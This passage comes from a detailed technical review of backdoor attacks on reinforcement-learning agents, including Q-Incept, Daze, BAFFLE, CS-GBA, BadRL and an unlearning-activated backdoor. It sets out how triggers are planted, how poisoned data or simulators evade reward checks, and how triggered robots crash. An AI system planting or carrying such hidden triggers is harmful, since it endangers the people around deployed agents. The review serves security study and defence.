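| Q*bert | Move right | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Pacman | Do nothing | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Frogger | Move down | 0.3% | 100% | 0% | 4.4% |
| CAGE-2 | Do nothing | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
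| Highway Merge | Merge right | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

The older attacks still work in Breakout, where doing nothing for a moment rarely matters, but they fail in Frogger, where one wrong step can get the frog hit by a car. The condition on $U - L$ predicts this pattern.

Q-Incept also had the highest clean return of the three attacks in five of the seven tasks. The exceptions were Highway Merge, where the differences were tiny, and Pacman, where agents averaged 583 points under Q-Incept and about 670 under the other two attacks.

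The Frogger result somewhat exaggerates the difference. At a lower poisoning rate of 0.1%, Q-Incept succeeded 89.5% of the time, SleeperNets 45.9% and TrojDRL 44.0%. The older attacks did better with less poisoning, possibly because ignoring the trigger is the best policy under bounded rewards and more triggered examples help the agent learn this.

The poisoning rate Q-Incept needs depends on the task. In Q*bert, it succeeded 98.3% of the time when it altered 0.03% of steps, but only 21.1% of the time at 0.01%. In CAGE-2, its success rate rose from about 30% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% to 100% at 1.5%. SleeperNets and TrojDRL never succeeded more than 6% of the time there, even at a poisoning rate of 2%.

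Highway Merge was the hardest task, partly because all its rewards are positive, so the attacker cannot insert real penalties. Training is also short, so the attacker's Q-network has little time to learn which actions are good. When Rathbun and colleagues gave the attacker a fully trained Q-network from the start, success rose from 61.6% to 93.4%. Such an attacker would need to have trained on the same task beforehand.

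### How much of the effect comes from the reward?

The best evidence comes from CAGE-2, where Rathbun and colleagues ran Q-Incept with the same method of choosing steps and the same altered rewards, but without changing the recorded actions. The success rate stayed below 5%, compared with 93.2% for the full attack. In that task, bounded changes to rewards achieve almost nothing unless the attacker also changes the actions.

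In most tasks, Q-Incept changed the recorded action on about half of the steps it poisoned. In CAGE-2, the share rose from about half to 87% by the end of training. By then, the agent had acted well on most of the steps the attack selected, so the attack had more good results to reassign to the target action.

The older attacks work far less well when rewards are limited. When Rathbun and colleagues tested them without the limit in 2026, SleeperNets succeeded 100% of the time in Frogger and TrojDRL 95.7%, also at a poisoning rate of 0.3%. With the limit, these figures were 0% and 4.4%. The two papers used somewhat different settings, but that can hardly explain the drop.

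How much the altered reward contributes therefore depends on how much harm the target action does. In Breakout, a small altered reward is enough without any change to the actions. In CAGE-2, nearly all of the effect depends on the altered actions. Nobody seems to have tested the opposite case, in which the attacker changes the actions but not the rewards. The theory suggests that this would often produce an agent with no clear preference between the target action and the action that is best without the attack, so the attack's success rate might be moderate and vary from run to run.

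A range check can't detect Q-Incept, because every reward it inserts is one the task could have produced. But the stored actions no longer match the ones the environment carried out, so an owner who kept a separate log of executed actions could detect the attack by comparing the two records.

### Leaving the reward alone

The 2025 attack still inserts false rewards and needs to read the real ones to find out which actions went well. An attacker who supplies only the simulator often can do neither. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun and colleagues introduce Daze, an attack for this situation.

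Daze relies on random actions being a bad choice in nearly every useful task. The simulator occasionally adds the trigger to the state it returns. If the agent ignores the trigger, the simulator replaces the agent's actions with random ones for the next several steps. The agent then performs badly, so the victim's code gives it low rewards. During these steps, the simulator also marks the observations, for example by adding noise, so that the agent can distinguish these "dazed" states from normal ones.

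If the agent takes the target action, the simulator doesn't carry it out. It returns the same state without the trigger and lets the agent choose again, so taking the target action in response to the trigger is harmless during training.

Suppose the robot is three steps from the door and the target action is "left". If it chooses left when it sees the yellow square, the simulator removes the square and leaves the robot where it was. The robot then walks to the door. It has lost one time step, so its return is 0.729 instead of 0.81.

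If the robot goes forward when it sees the square, the simulator picks its next three actions at random. Each is equally likely to be left or forward, and left takes the robot into the stairwell. The chance of three forward moves in a row is one in eight, so disobeying is worth about $0.125 \times 0.81 \approx 0.10$. The robot learns to choose left, although no one has changed its rewards.

The theoretical version of the attack removes even the small delay, and the comparison becomes

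$$Q(\delta(s), a^{+}) = V(s) \;>\; V_{\text{rand}}(s) = Q(\delta(s), a) \quad \text{for every } a \neq a^{+},$$

where $V_{\text{rand}}(s)$ is the expected return from acting at random for a while and then normally. From this, Rathbun and colleagues prove that an optimal agent in the altered simulator always takes the target action in triggered states. Such an agent is never dazed, so everything else it experiences is the original task, and its normal behaviour is optimal there too.

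The proof assumes that random behaviour is never part of an optimal policy. A task could break this assumption in some states, for example where two routes to the goal are equally long. The attack should still work if random actions are likely to lead the agent to states where the choice of action does matter.

Daze and inception both give the agent false experience of what the target action does when the trigger is present. Inception falsifies the record afterwards, while Daze falsifies the events themselves. The agent correctly learns which actions earn the most reward in that experience, and the harm comes in deployment, where the target action has its real consequences.

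This also explains how Daze avoids the limit that Rangi and colleagues proved for attackers who can change only actions. Their attacker could interfere only when the agent disobeyed, and in their example it could at best make disobedience no better than obedience. Daze also interferes when the agent obeys, by protecting it from the result of obeying.

### Daze in simulated robots and Atari games

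Rathbun and colleagues tested Daze on two tasks they built themselves and three robot tasks in the MuJoCo simulator: Half Cheetah, Hopper and Reacher (in which a jointed arm has to touch a target). For comparison, they adapted TrojDRL and SleeperNets to continuous controls by making the altered reward depend on how far the agent's action was from the target action. The trigger appeared on 1% of steps. All figures in the table are from simulation.

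| Task | Daze: success | TrojDRL: success | SleeperNets: success | Daze: clean return | Unpoisoned return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 92.4% | 20.3% | 3.3% | 1,628 | 1,736 |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 25.6% | 7.5% | 2,322 | 2,085 |
| Reacher | 98.5% | 65.5% | 0% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Intersection | 92.3% | 65.5% | 99.8% | 227 | 238 |
| Waiter | 93.2% | 5.4% | 74.5% | 393 | 441 |

Daze clearly works without access to the rewards, but the MuJoCo results are weaker evidence that it works better than reward poisoning. The adapted version of TrojDRL reached only 25.6% in Hopper, where a fixed reward of 1 had almost always worked for Ma and colleagues. The two studies differ in several ways, and the low figure may reflect this adaptation more than altered rewards in general. Q-Incept is missing from the comparison because it has no version for continuous controls.

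Daze also has an advantage with continuous controls, where an agent rarely hits the exact target action by chance. Daze makes the dazed period longer the further the agent's action is from the target, so the agent can find the target gradually.

In Hopper, with the trigger on 1% of steps, lengthening the dazed period from the shortest setting to the longest, which was 16 times as long, raised the attack's success rate from 40% to 96%. Showing the trigger more often didn't help much. When Rathbun and colleagues combined the longest period with a trigger on 2% of steps, the average clean return fell by about a third.

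The stated poisoning rate excludes the steps on which the agent was dazed. These added between 0.19% and 0.3% of training steps in Reacher and Hopper, 2% in Half Cheetah and 2.3% in Intersection. Daze interfered with up to about three times as many steps as the other attacks. Rathbun and colleagues report that raising the poisoning rate of the other attacks didn't improve their success and often reduced the agent's clean return.

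Reward poisoning holds up much better in Atari games, where the agent chooses from a short list of moves. The attacks in the next table all had a poisoning rate of 0.3%, and the older ones could use rewards of any size.

| Game | Daze | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 99.3% | 100% | 100% | 88.2% |
| Frogger | 99.9% | 99.2% | 100% | 95.7% |
| Pacman | 99.4% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% |
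| Breakout | 97.6% | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |

Daze nearly matches the best reward-based attacks here. The paper claims that Daze preserves the agents' normal performance much better, but the figures don't really support this. Both SleeperNets and TrojDRL had higher clean returns in Breakout. The clean returns listed for Q-Incept are identical to those the 2025 paper reported for lower poisoning rates. In Q*bert, Daze's 18,052 points are slightly below the 18,381 that the 2025 paper reported for Q-Incept at 0.3% poisoning.

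Daze works with more than one training algorithm. With TD3, which learns action values for continuous controls, Daze succeeded at least 99.5% of the time in all three MuJoCo tasks. Rathbun and colleagues think this is because TD3 directly learns that dazed states have low value and carries that low value back to the action that led there. With a deep Q-network in Breakout, Daze succeeded 74% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.3% and 90% at 1%.

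### Two physical robots

Rathbun and colleagues also trained agents for the Intersection and Waiter tasks entirely in simulation, then tested them on physical robots with depth cameras. The trigger was a plus-shaped piece of foam hanging from the ceiling. During training, they varied the simulated trigger's position and size slightly so that the agent would recognise the real object.

In Intersection, a small wheeled TurtleBot 2 has to wait for another robot to clear a crossing before driving through. It waited and crossed safely when the foam was absent, but drove into the other robot when the foam was in view. In one run, it had already begun to stop when the foam came into view, but then kept going and hit the other robot.

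In Waiter, a larger Fetch robot carries a ball on a plate to a table three metres away. It normally moved slowly enough to keep the ball balanced. When it saw the foam, it turned sharply left, crashed into a wall and dropped the ball.

Rathbun and colleagues believe these were the first backdoors of this kind to cause harmful behaviour in real robots. The evidence is videos, plus wheel-speed recordings from two runs per task, so there is no success rate for the physical tests. The real rooms were also built to match the simulated ones closely, with plain walls that hid the background. The tests show that a backdoor can survive the move from simulation to hardware, but not how often it would in a cluttered building.

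In simulation, the adapted SleeperNets was the more reliable attack in Intersection, with 99.8% success. Its average clean return was 159, compared with 238 for an unpoisoned agent, but the standard deviation was 138. One failed training run out of five would produce figures like these, so SleeperNets may have left normal driving almost intact in most of the agents.

An attacker who supplies a simulator could hide Daze among features that robotics engineers expect. Simulators often add random noise to images and actions so that the trained robot can cope with imperfect sensors and motors. The random actions and marked images of a dazed state could look like this noise. A false reward is harder to disguise, because the victim can usually recalculate what the reward should have been.

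### Other ways to avoid touching the reward

The attacker in *Fox in the Henhouse* is another player, and it also works by changing what follows the victim's actions. It normally tries to win, but now and then it performs a chosen sequence of moves as the trigger. If the victim responds with the desired sequence, the attacker starts losing on purpose, and the victim receives genuine rewards for winning. With 3% of the training data corrupted in this way, the attack's success rate peaked at over 90%, and the trigger reduced the victim's return by 80%.

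Other attackers change only what the agent sees. In *Execute Order 66*, Foley, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) made tiny changes to the training images and left the actions and rewards alone. They calculated each change so that the agent's ordinary learning step would also push the agent towards an action the attacker had chosen. In Breakout, they altered 5% of the images, changing each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The trained agents then took the chosen action at least 97% of the time when a faint pattern of vertical lines covered a quarter of the screen.

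The method was less stealthy in Seaquest, a more complex game. With a quarter of the images altered, agents taught to make one of three unsuitable moves in a single chosen situation earned roughly half their normal score. The attacker also needs to know the agent's parameters throughout training. The attack failed when Foley and colleagues calculated the changes using a different agent, even though they altered every image.

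One of Vyas and colleagues' two attacks, InfrectroRL, involves no training and instead edits a finished agent's network directly. The attacker picks one neuron in each layer, sets the first to respond only to the trigger's pixels, and strengthens the connections between them until the signal forces the target action at the output. This takes minutes of computing and no training data. In six Atari games, the edited agents took the target action at least 99% of the time when the trigger was present and lost between 73% and 100% of their return. Without the trigger, they kept at least 85% of their normal performance. Because the attack happens after training, no check on the rewards, the simulator or the training records would reveal it.

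## How does it work when the agent learns from a stored dataset?

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of records and never acts during training. Each record holds a state, the action that a person or an earlier agent took there, the reward, and the state that followed. Engineers use this method where trial and error would be slow or dangerous, as in driving or medical treatment. The agent can't try the actions itself, so it can't discover that a recorded reward is false.

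An outside firm that labels a dataset could alter it, as could the dataset's publisher. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) note in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* that the makers of several leading driving datasets used external labelling services.

### Why false rewards may not be enough

Offline agents can be surprisingly insensitive to the rewards in their data. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents, many of them on wrong rewards: all zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards with the sign reversed. On many datasets, the agents trained on wrong rewards still performed well, and a few did better than agents trained on the true rewards.

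The effect arises partly from how people collect data. In Hopper, recording stops when the robot falls, so the longest recordings come from robots that stayed upright. Many offline algorithms are also pessimistic, meaning they treat anything the data don't cover as likely to turn out badly. A pessimistic agent therefore favours behaviour that keeps it within the recorded situations, which in Hopper means not falling over. The effect disappears when recordings of good and bad behaviour are equally long. In Half-Cheetah, every recording runs for 1,000 steps, and agents trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than agents that imitated the data.

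An attacker who changes only the rewards faces the same obstacle, because the examples of good behaviour stay in the dataset. The attack in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gumaste and Singh, 2024) gets round this by finding good and bad policies that the data already cover and altering the rewards so that the bad ones seem to earn more. It has no trigger and needs a dataset that already contains bad behaviour, whereas an attacker who can edit whole records can add the bad behaviour.

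### Writing bad actions into the data

*BAFFLE* poisoned stored datasets in 2022 for three simulated robots and a simulated car. The attacker must first find out which actions are bad. Low rewards in the dataset are a poor guide, because a reasonably competent policy usually collected the data. The attacker therefore trains a weak agent on the same dataset to minimise its return. In Half-Cheetah, the weak agent's return was −374, compared with 4,706 for the best normal agent.

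The attacker then picks 10% of the records at random, adds the trigger to the state in each and replaces the recorded action with the weak agent's choice. In the robot tasks, the trigger sets three velocity readings to their median values. In the driving task, Carla-Lane, it is a white patch covering less than 1% of the camera image. Finally, the attacker sets the reward in these records to the 75th percentile of the rewards in the dataset. This is static reward poisoning with a bonus and no penalty, and a check for out-of-range rewards wouldn't catch it.

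Such an ordinary reward can be enough because the attacker leaves the next state, $s'$, in the record, although it resulted from the original action. An algorithm that learns action values will therefore estimate the weak agent's action $a_w$ as worth about

$$Q(\delta(s), a_w) \approx r_h + \gamma V(s'),$$

where $r_h$ is the false reward. As in adversarial inception, the bad action gets the credit for a good one. For the robot three steps from the door, going left would appear to be worth $r_h + 0.81$.

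### How much return the agents lost

The experimenters trained agents on the poisoned data with nine offline algorithms. Without the trigger, these agents performed only 3.4% worse on average than agents trained on clean data. The table shows the average drop in performance with the trigger, on a scale where 100% means the agent did as badly as the weak agent.

| Task | Trigger every 10 steps | Trigger every 50 steps | Trigger once, for 20 steps |
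|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 45.8% | 28.3% | 63.2% |
| Half-Cheetah | 36.2% | 12.9% | 53.9% |
| Walker2D | 59.9% | 14.9% | 64.7% |
| Carla-Lane | 20.1% | 5.2% | 47.4% |

A full robot episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the last two columns both involve 20 triggered steps. Triggering 20 steps in a row did far more damage than triggering 20 spread out, and more than even 100 spread out. A robot can presumably recover from a single bad movement but not from many in a row.

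The average loss of 47.4% on Carla-Lane is misleading because five of the nine agents had hardly learned to drive. Their returns without the trigger were 49 or lower, compared with 440 for the best normal agent. One of the five is recorded as a 94% loss because its return fell from −16 to −135. The three best agents lost between 9% and 36% of their returns.

The experimenters showed the same triggers to agents trained on clean data, once every 20 steps, to measure how much of the loss came from the trigger merely disturbing the agent's input. These agents lost 3.3% of their return on average (4.0% in the robot tasks and 1.3% in the driving task), while the poisoned agents lost 27.4% under the same schedule. The disturbance alone therefore explains roughly an eighth of the poisoned agents' loss, and the planted behaviour explains most of the rest. The experimenters didn't run this control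 for the trigger that lasts 20 steps, which caused the largest losses. Freezing three velocity readings for that long might disturb a clean agent more than a brief, occasional trigger does.

### Do cautious algorithms resist?

An offline agent can badly overestimate the value of an action that isn't in its dataset, and it can't correct the error by trying the action. Conservative algorithms guard against this. CQL lowers its value estimates for actions that the data don't support, BCQ chooses only among actions similar to the recorded ones, and IQL learns without evaluating unrecorded actions.

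These precautions might also protect against a backdoor. If the planted action or the trigger looks unlike anything else in the data, the algorithm may give the action a low value despite its false reward. But the precautions rely on the assumption that no one has tampered with the data. If every record that contains the trigger shows the bad action, staying close to the data favours that action.

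Early results on cautious algorithms were mixed. *BAFFLE*'s 20-step trigger reduced returns by an average of 49.5% for CQL agents, 53.0% for IQL agents and 56.5% for BCQ agents, compared with around 60% for most of the other algorithms, so caution helped a little. *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (2023) found that IQL withstood three of four types of random data corruption, though this is a weaker test than a deliberate attack.

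Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CS-GBA*, designed an attack specifically for conservative algorithms. It alters 5% of the records, half as many as *BAFFLE*, and chooses them by their temporal-difference error:

$$\delta_{TD} = \big|\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\big| .$$

The attacker poisons records with a large gap between the value an agent trained on the clean data expected from an action and the value the record implies. These records change the agent's value estimates most.

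To make the trigger, the attacker takes one sensor reading that normally varies together with others and sets it to its 95th percentile. That reading is ordinary by itself, but it rarely occurs in combination with the others. The attacker then shifts the recorded action in small steps towards lower-value actions, so the planted action is harmful but still resembles real ones. The published algorithm sets the false reward at the 75th percentile, although the text describes it as the maximum.

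The table shows the share of their clean return that these agents lost, calculated from the published scores.

| Task | Algorithm | Trigger every 10 steps | Trigger every 20 steps | Trigger once, for 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | CQL | 87% | 8% | 48% |
| Walker2D | IQL | 90% | 39% | 42% |
| Walker2D | BCQ | 82% | 47% | 43% |
| Half-Cheetah | CQL | 39% | 22% | 8% |
| Half-Cheetah | IQL | 49% | 39% | 4% |
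| Half-Cheetah | BCQ | 29% | 17% | 4% |
| Hopper | CQL | 98% | 29% | 35% |
| Hopper | IQL | 97% | 11% | 22% |
| Hopper | BCQ | 48% | 26% | 14% |

Conservative algorithms don't prevent the backdoor, but the damage depends heavily on how often the trigger appears. In Walker2D, the CQL agent lost 87% of its return when the trigger appeared every 10 steps and only 8% when it appeared every 20. When it appeared every 50 steps, no CQL agent lost more than 10%.

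*CS-GBA* does not test the trigger on unpoisoned agents, but another of its experiments is a rough substitute. When Zhao and colleagues poisoned random records instead of chosen ones, with everything else unchanged, showing the trigger every 10 steps reduced CQL agents' return by 15% in Walker2D, 31% in Half-Cheetah and 48% in Hopper. Some of that loss may come from a partly learned backdoor and some from the trigger disturbing the agent's input. In Walker2D, most of the full attack's effect depended on which records were poisoned. In Half-Cheetah, where the full attack lowered return by 39%, the disturbance could account for much of the effect.

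Altering more records did not make the backdoor better. Doubling their share to 10% cut the CQL agent's clean return in Hopper from 1,941 to 937. *BAFFLE*'s median trigger caused nearly the same drop at 5%, probably because median readings are so common that the agent responded to normal states as if the trigger were present.

Later groups also had trouble reproducing the losses in return reported in 2022. That year, the 20-step trigger reduced the CQL agent's return in Half-Cheetah by 64%. When Zhao and colleagues reran the attack at the same poisoning rate, the loss was 3%. In *UBA-ORL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reran it on six combinations of task and algorithm, using a different trigger shown for 10 steps. The average loss was 16%, compared with about 44% for the same combinations in 2022. For IQL in Hopper, the loss fell from 80% to zero. The different trigger may explain part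 of the gap between the *UBA-ORL* and 2022 results, but the 2022 percentages are probably a poor guide to what an attacker could expect with a new implementation.

### How much does the false reward contribute?

*BAFFLE* also tested behaviour cloning, which ignores rewards and imitates the recorded actions. Those agents lost 60% of their return on average under the 20-step trigger, more than the CQL or IQL agents. The false reward can't have affected them, so the substituted actions alone must have caused the loss.

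The same seems to hold for Decision Transformers, which treat a recording as a sequence and learn to predict the next action. They receive the sum of the rewards still to come as an input, but they don't try to maximise it. In *TrojanTO*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025) planted target actions in already trained Decision Transformers by training them further on poisoned recordings. Changing the reward attached to the target action had almost no effect on attack success or clean return. The choice of target action mattered far more. The attack succeeded at least 99% of the time when the target action set every control to its maximum, but 11% of the time in the two-legged Walker task when it set every control to zero.

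No one has measured how much the false reward contributes when the algorithm does learn from rewards. Zhao and colleagues varied the choice of records, the trigger and the planted action, but not the reward. Since the altered record already shows the bad action leading to a good next state, the false reward may matter less than the name "reward poisoning" suggests.

### Other cars as the trigger

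Chen and colleagues used in-distribution triggers, such as two cars passing the agent's car at the same moment, one on each side. In a sample of US traffic recordings, only 0.13% of passing events matched this pattern. The attacker altered 10% of the training data to make the agent suddenly turn left after seeing the pattern, and set the false reward to half the largest final reward.

At first, the agents also turned left when only one car passed. Chen and colleagues fixed this by adding an equal number of examples that paired a similar but harmless manoeuvre with normal driving. Agents trained without these examples failed to reach their destination in 78 to 100% of the episodes that contained such a manoeuvre, compared with at most 13% for agents trained with them.

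When the agent was trained with an algorithm called COptiDICE, the real trigger raised its failure rate from 0% to 100% on the easiest map and from 33% to 100% on the hardest. The attack didn't work against behaviour cloning on the hardest map, where the agent failed 35% of the time without the trigger and 31% with it.

Filtering the data for safety gave little protection. One version of behaviour cloning trained only on recordings with a low safety cost, but the poisoned recordings also had low costs, so they passed the filter. Agents trained this way failed in 71 to 92% of episodes when the trigger was present, compared with 35 to 48% without it.

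### A backdoor that deletion switches on

Wang and colleagues found a way to keep the backdoor largely inactive until after the owner has tested the agent. The attacker contributes two batches of recordings with the same trigger and the same high rewards. One batch shows bad actions, as in *BAFFLE*, and the other, the camouflage, shows the original good actions. An agent that trains on both tends to respond weakly to the trigger because the two batches pair it with conflicting actions.

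The attacker then asks the data provider to delete the camouflage, for example by invoking a privacy law that lets contributors withdraw their data. The provider removes the camouflage's influence from the agent, a process called *unlearning*, and only the bad lesson remains. In the main experiments, the provider did this by retraining from scratch without the deleted recordings.

Showing the trigger for 10 steps reduced the agents' return by an average of 10% before the deletion and 34% afterwards. As a control, Wang and colleagues deleted an equal number of clean recordings instead. The table gives the return lost to the trigger, in points, so a negative number means the agent did better with the trigger. TD3+BC combines value learning with imitation of the data.

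| Task | Algorithm | Before deletion | After deleting clean data | After deleting the camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | TD3+BC | 173 | 244 | 934 |
| Hopper | BCQ | 663 | 405 | 1,626 |
| Hopper | IQL | 936 | 787 | 1,110 |
| Walker2D | TD3+BC | 131 | 219 | 786 |
| Walker2D | BCQ | −106 | −303 | 877 |
| Walker2D | IQL | 217 | −154 | 464 |

Deleting the camouflage increased the loss in all six cases, while deleting clean data increased it only slightly in two, so retraining on less data doesn't explain the effect. The attack was poorly concealed with IQL in Hopper, where the trigger already reduced the agent's return by 26% before any deletion. The result for BCQ in Walker2D is also weaker than it looks, because deleting the camouflage mostly raised the agent's return without the trigger, from 1,716 to 2,654, while its return with the trigger barely changed, from 1,822 to 1,777.

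Retraining from scratch is expensive, so a provider might use a faster, approximate method of unlearning. In three combinations tested with one such method, the trigger reduced the agents' return by 25% to 33% after the deletion. The attacker needs a provider that lets a contributor withdraw one batch and leave another in place, because deleting everything from that contributor would also remove the bad actions. Wang and colleagues also chose the mix of bad and camouflage recordings separately for each task and algorithm. An outside contributor who doesn't know the owner's algorithm would have to guess the mix.

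## Does the trigger actually make the agent fail at its task?

An agent can take the target action every time the trigger appears and still do its task well. The damage depends on how much that action reduces the agent's expected return in the states where the trigger appears. The performance difference lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, shows how to add up these losses.

### Adding up the damage

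Let $\pi$ be the agent's behaviour when nobody shows it the trigger, and $\tilde{\pi}$ the same agent's behaviour when someone shows it the trigger at certain steps. The return lost to the trigger is

$$V^{\pi}(s_0) - V^{\tilde{\pi}}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{\pi}}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t}\,\big(V^{\pi}(s_t) - Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

The loss adds up how much worse the triggered agent's action was than acting normally in each state it visited. The term in the inner brackets is the advantage with its sign reversed.

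The lemma holds because $Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)$ is the average of $r_t + \gamma V^{\pi}(s_{t+1})$. In the sum, the value of each later state is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. That leaves the value of the first state minus the rewards the agent collected. If the agent has no memory, it acts normally whenever the trigger is absent, so those steps add nothing on average and the whole loss comes from the triggered steps.

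Attacks with a 100% success rate can reduce an agent's total reward by very different amounts. Suppose an agent can earn 20 points on a task, with no discounting. If the trigger appears on ten steps and makes the agent pause each time, losing 0.1 points per pause, the agent loses 1 point, or 5%. If the trigger appears once and makes the agent step off a ledge, the agent loses all the points it had yet to earn, which is 20 at the start but only 5 if it has already earned 15.

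The same contrast appears in the reward function for the TurtleBot3 in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*. The robot receives up to 0.22 per step for driving at full speed and 0.02 for standing still, over at most 500 steps, and a collision ends the episode. A robot that stands still for ten steps loses about 2 of a possible 110 points, while one that hits an obstacle at the start loses nearly all of them. The paper's attack success rate counts either behaviour as a success if the attacker wanted it.

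For several of the strongest attacks, there is no published measurement of how much reward the agent loses when it sees the trigger. Rathbun and colleagues evaluated Q-Incept, their attack with bounded rewards, only by attack success and clean return. The main comparisons for SleeperNets and Daze use the same two measures. A 100% success rate in Frogger therefore means that the agent moves down whenever it sees the trigger, but how many points it loses by doing so is unknown.

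### Why the worst actions are the hardest to teach

The lemma turns the condition for static reward poisoning into a statement about harm. Suppose the target action and the agent's usual action would have earned the same real reward on the step itself. The future return that the agent gives up by obeying is then exactly the damage in the lemma, so it obeys a one-step trigger only if

$$2c > V^{\pi}(s) - Q^{\pi}(s,a^{+}).$$

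So the attacker's change to the reward has to outweigh the points the agent loses by taking the action. In the 20-point task, teaching a pause that loses 0.1 points requires a $c$ of just over 0.05, while teaching a step off the ledge at the start requires a $c$ of more than 10. An attacker limited to rewards of 1 and −1 can teach only actions that lose less than 2 points each, and would need more than ten triggered steps to take away all 20.

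This is an inference from the condition, and nobody seems to have tested it by measuring how much an action hurts the agent's performance and then how much reward is needed to teach it. But it fits the bounded-reward results for Breakout and Frogger, which Rathbun and colleagues also explain by how much a single wrong move hurts performance. They found Breakout the easiest task to poison "by far", and suggest that Safety Car was fairly easy too because the car accelerates weakly.

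The inference has weak points. The ranking of games by harm is a judgement, because the experimenters didn't measure the return when the trigger was present. They were also unsure why CAGE-2 was so hard, and suspected that its large number of possible actions contributed, along with the harm from doing nothing. The condition also treats each state separately, whereas a neural network generalises. An agent that has learned to obey the trigger in a thousand harmless states might also obey it at the ledge, even if no reward it received there would justify doing so.

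Adapting the reward means the attacker doesn't have to guess how large it must be, but SleeperNets and the attack by Ma and colleagues both still need larger rewards for more harmful actions. Q-Incept and Daze avoid this by making the target action look harmless during training. An attacker can also avoid it by changing the agent's goal, which leaves the agent no normal reward to give up. The simplest workaround is to teach an action that needs only a small reward and show the trigger for longer, as *TrojDRL* did in Breakout.

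### Robots that fall over

Zhang and colleagues provide the clearest measurements of harm from altered rewards alone. For Hopper and Walker2D, they chose extreme joint torques meant to make the robot fall at once. The trigger was an unusual head angle, such as a backward lean of more than 34 degrees in Walker2D.

They also showed the trigger to unpoisoned agents. In Hopper, the trigger lowered the unpoisoned agent's reward from 3,486 to 3,449 and the poisoned agent's from 3,410 to 610. In Walker2D, the unpoisoned agent's reward fell from 3,541 to 3,350 and the poisoned agent's from 3,378 to 962. The odd head angle by itself therefore reduced reward by about 1% in Hopper and 5% in Walker2D, and the backdoor caused nearly all of the remaining loss.

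In the paper's headline results, the Hopper agent's performance fell by 82.31% with the trigger and 2.18% without it, while the Walker2D agent's fell by 71.27% and 4.59%. These results use different settings of the attack's margin, 0.5 for Hopper and 0.25 for Walker2D. At 0.5, the Walker2D agent lost 85% with the trigger but also 26% without it, which an owner would probably notice. At 0.25, the Hopper agent lost 85% with the trigger and 7% without it, so this setting comes close to producing both headline results.

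Results were weaker on CartPole, where the backdoor had little effect when the attacker made only very small changes to the rewards. With the trigger present, the poisoned agent's return was 5% below an unpoisoned agent's at the smallest margin, 26% below at a margin of 0.5, and 71% below at 4.0.

The harm was much greater in the paper's comparison of several attacks on CartPole. The learned attack cut the return from 497 to 8, but cruder attacks did about as well. Giving the largest possible reward for the target action and the smallest for any other cut the return to 7, and a fixed penalty for not taking the target action cut it to 9. The paper doesn't state which margin it used in this comparison, so it is hard to say why the learned attack left a return of 8 here and at least 136 in the other experiment.

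The design of the trigger may explain why fixed rewards were enough. The trigger is the cart being more than 0.5 units to the right of centre, and the target action pushes the cart further right. The attacker sets the cart's position once, at the first step. Each push does little harm by itself, but an agent that takes the target action stays in the triggered region and keeps pushing until the pole falls.

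Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that teaching an agent to lose its balance is relatively easy, and suggest that redirecting it to a different task would better demonstrate what an attacker could do.

### Picking the moments that matter

Cui and colleagues built the lemma's central quantity into their attack, BadRL. They define the *attack value* of a state as

$$V_A(s) = Q^{*}(s,\pi^{*}(s)) - Q^{*}(s,a^{+}),$$

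where $\pi^{*}$ is the best policy for the real task and $Q^{*}$ gives its action values. This is the damage from taking the target action once and then playing perfectly. The attacker estimates it with a private simulator and keeps a list of the attack values seen so far. A state qualifies for the trigger only if its value falls within a chosen top percentage of that list. The attacker applies the same rule after training, so the trigger appears only when a mistake would be expensive.

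The table compares BadRL with Cui and colleagues' own runs of *TrojDRL*. "Return lost" compares the triggered agent with a normally trained one.

| Game | BadRL: steps triggered | BadRL: obeyed | BadRL: return lost | TrojDRL: steps triggered | TrojDRL: obeyed | TrojDRL: return lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 4.7% | 100% | 100% | 12.5% | 99.4% | 87.8% |
| Breakout | 0.5% | 100% | 84.9% | 1.0% | 26.8% | 3.1% |
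| Q*bert | 1.0% | 100% | 75.9% | 2.0% | 35.3% | 5.4% |
| Space Invaders | 4.9% | 100% | 76.1% | 8.6% | 15.9% | 32.6% |

In Breakout, showing the trigger on about one step in 200 cut the agent's return by 85%. The player spends most of the game waiting for the ball to come back, so a well-timed wrong move does far more damage than many wrong moves at random times.

Equal obedience did not mean equal harm. A variant of BadRL that designs its trigger differently also achieved 100% obedience in Pong, but its agents lost 59% of the return instead of all of it. The variant showed the trigger on 2.6% of steps, against 4.7% for the main attack. (Percentages are awkward in Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, so a 100% loss could mean breaking even or losing every point, depending on how the score was scaled.)

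In the *TrojDRL* rows, the trigger did no measurable harm in Q*bert or Breakout. In Q*bert, the poisoned agent kept 78% of a normally trained agent's return without the trigger and 95% with it. In Breakout, it kept 95% without and 97% with. The lost return includes any damage the poisoning did to ordinary play. These runs apparently altered only 0.002 to 0.003% of training steps, roughly a tenth of the rate *TrojDRL* used in 2019, which may be why the agents so rarely responded to the trigger as intended.

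There are no figures for an unpoisoned agent that sees BadRL's trigger. This comparison matters because the attack tunes the trigger to the agent's network, and a tuned pattern could disrupt play without any backdoor. In Breakout, the variant's agents scored 5% below normal without the trigger. With the trigger, they scored 20% below normal, even though they took the target action only 0.4% of the time. Something other than the target action must have caused most of that 20% loss.

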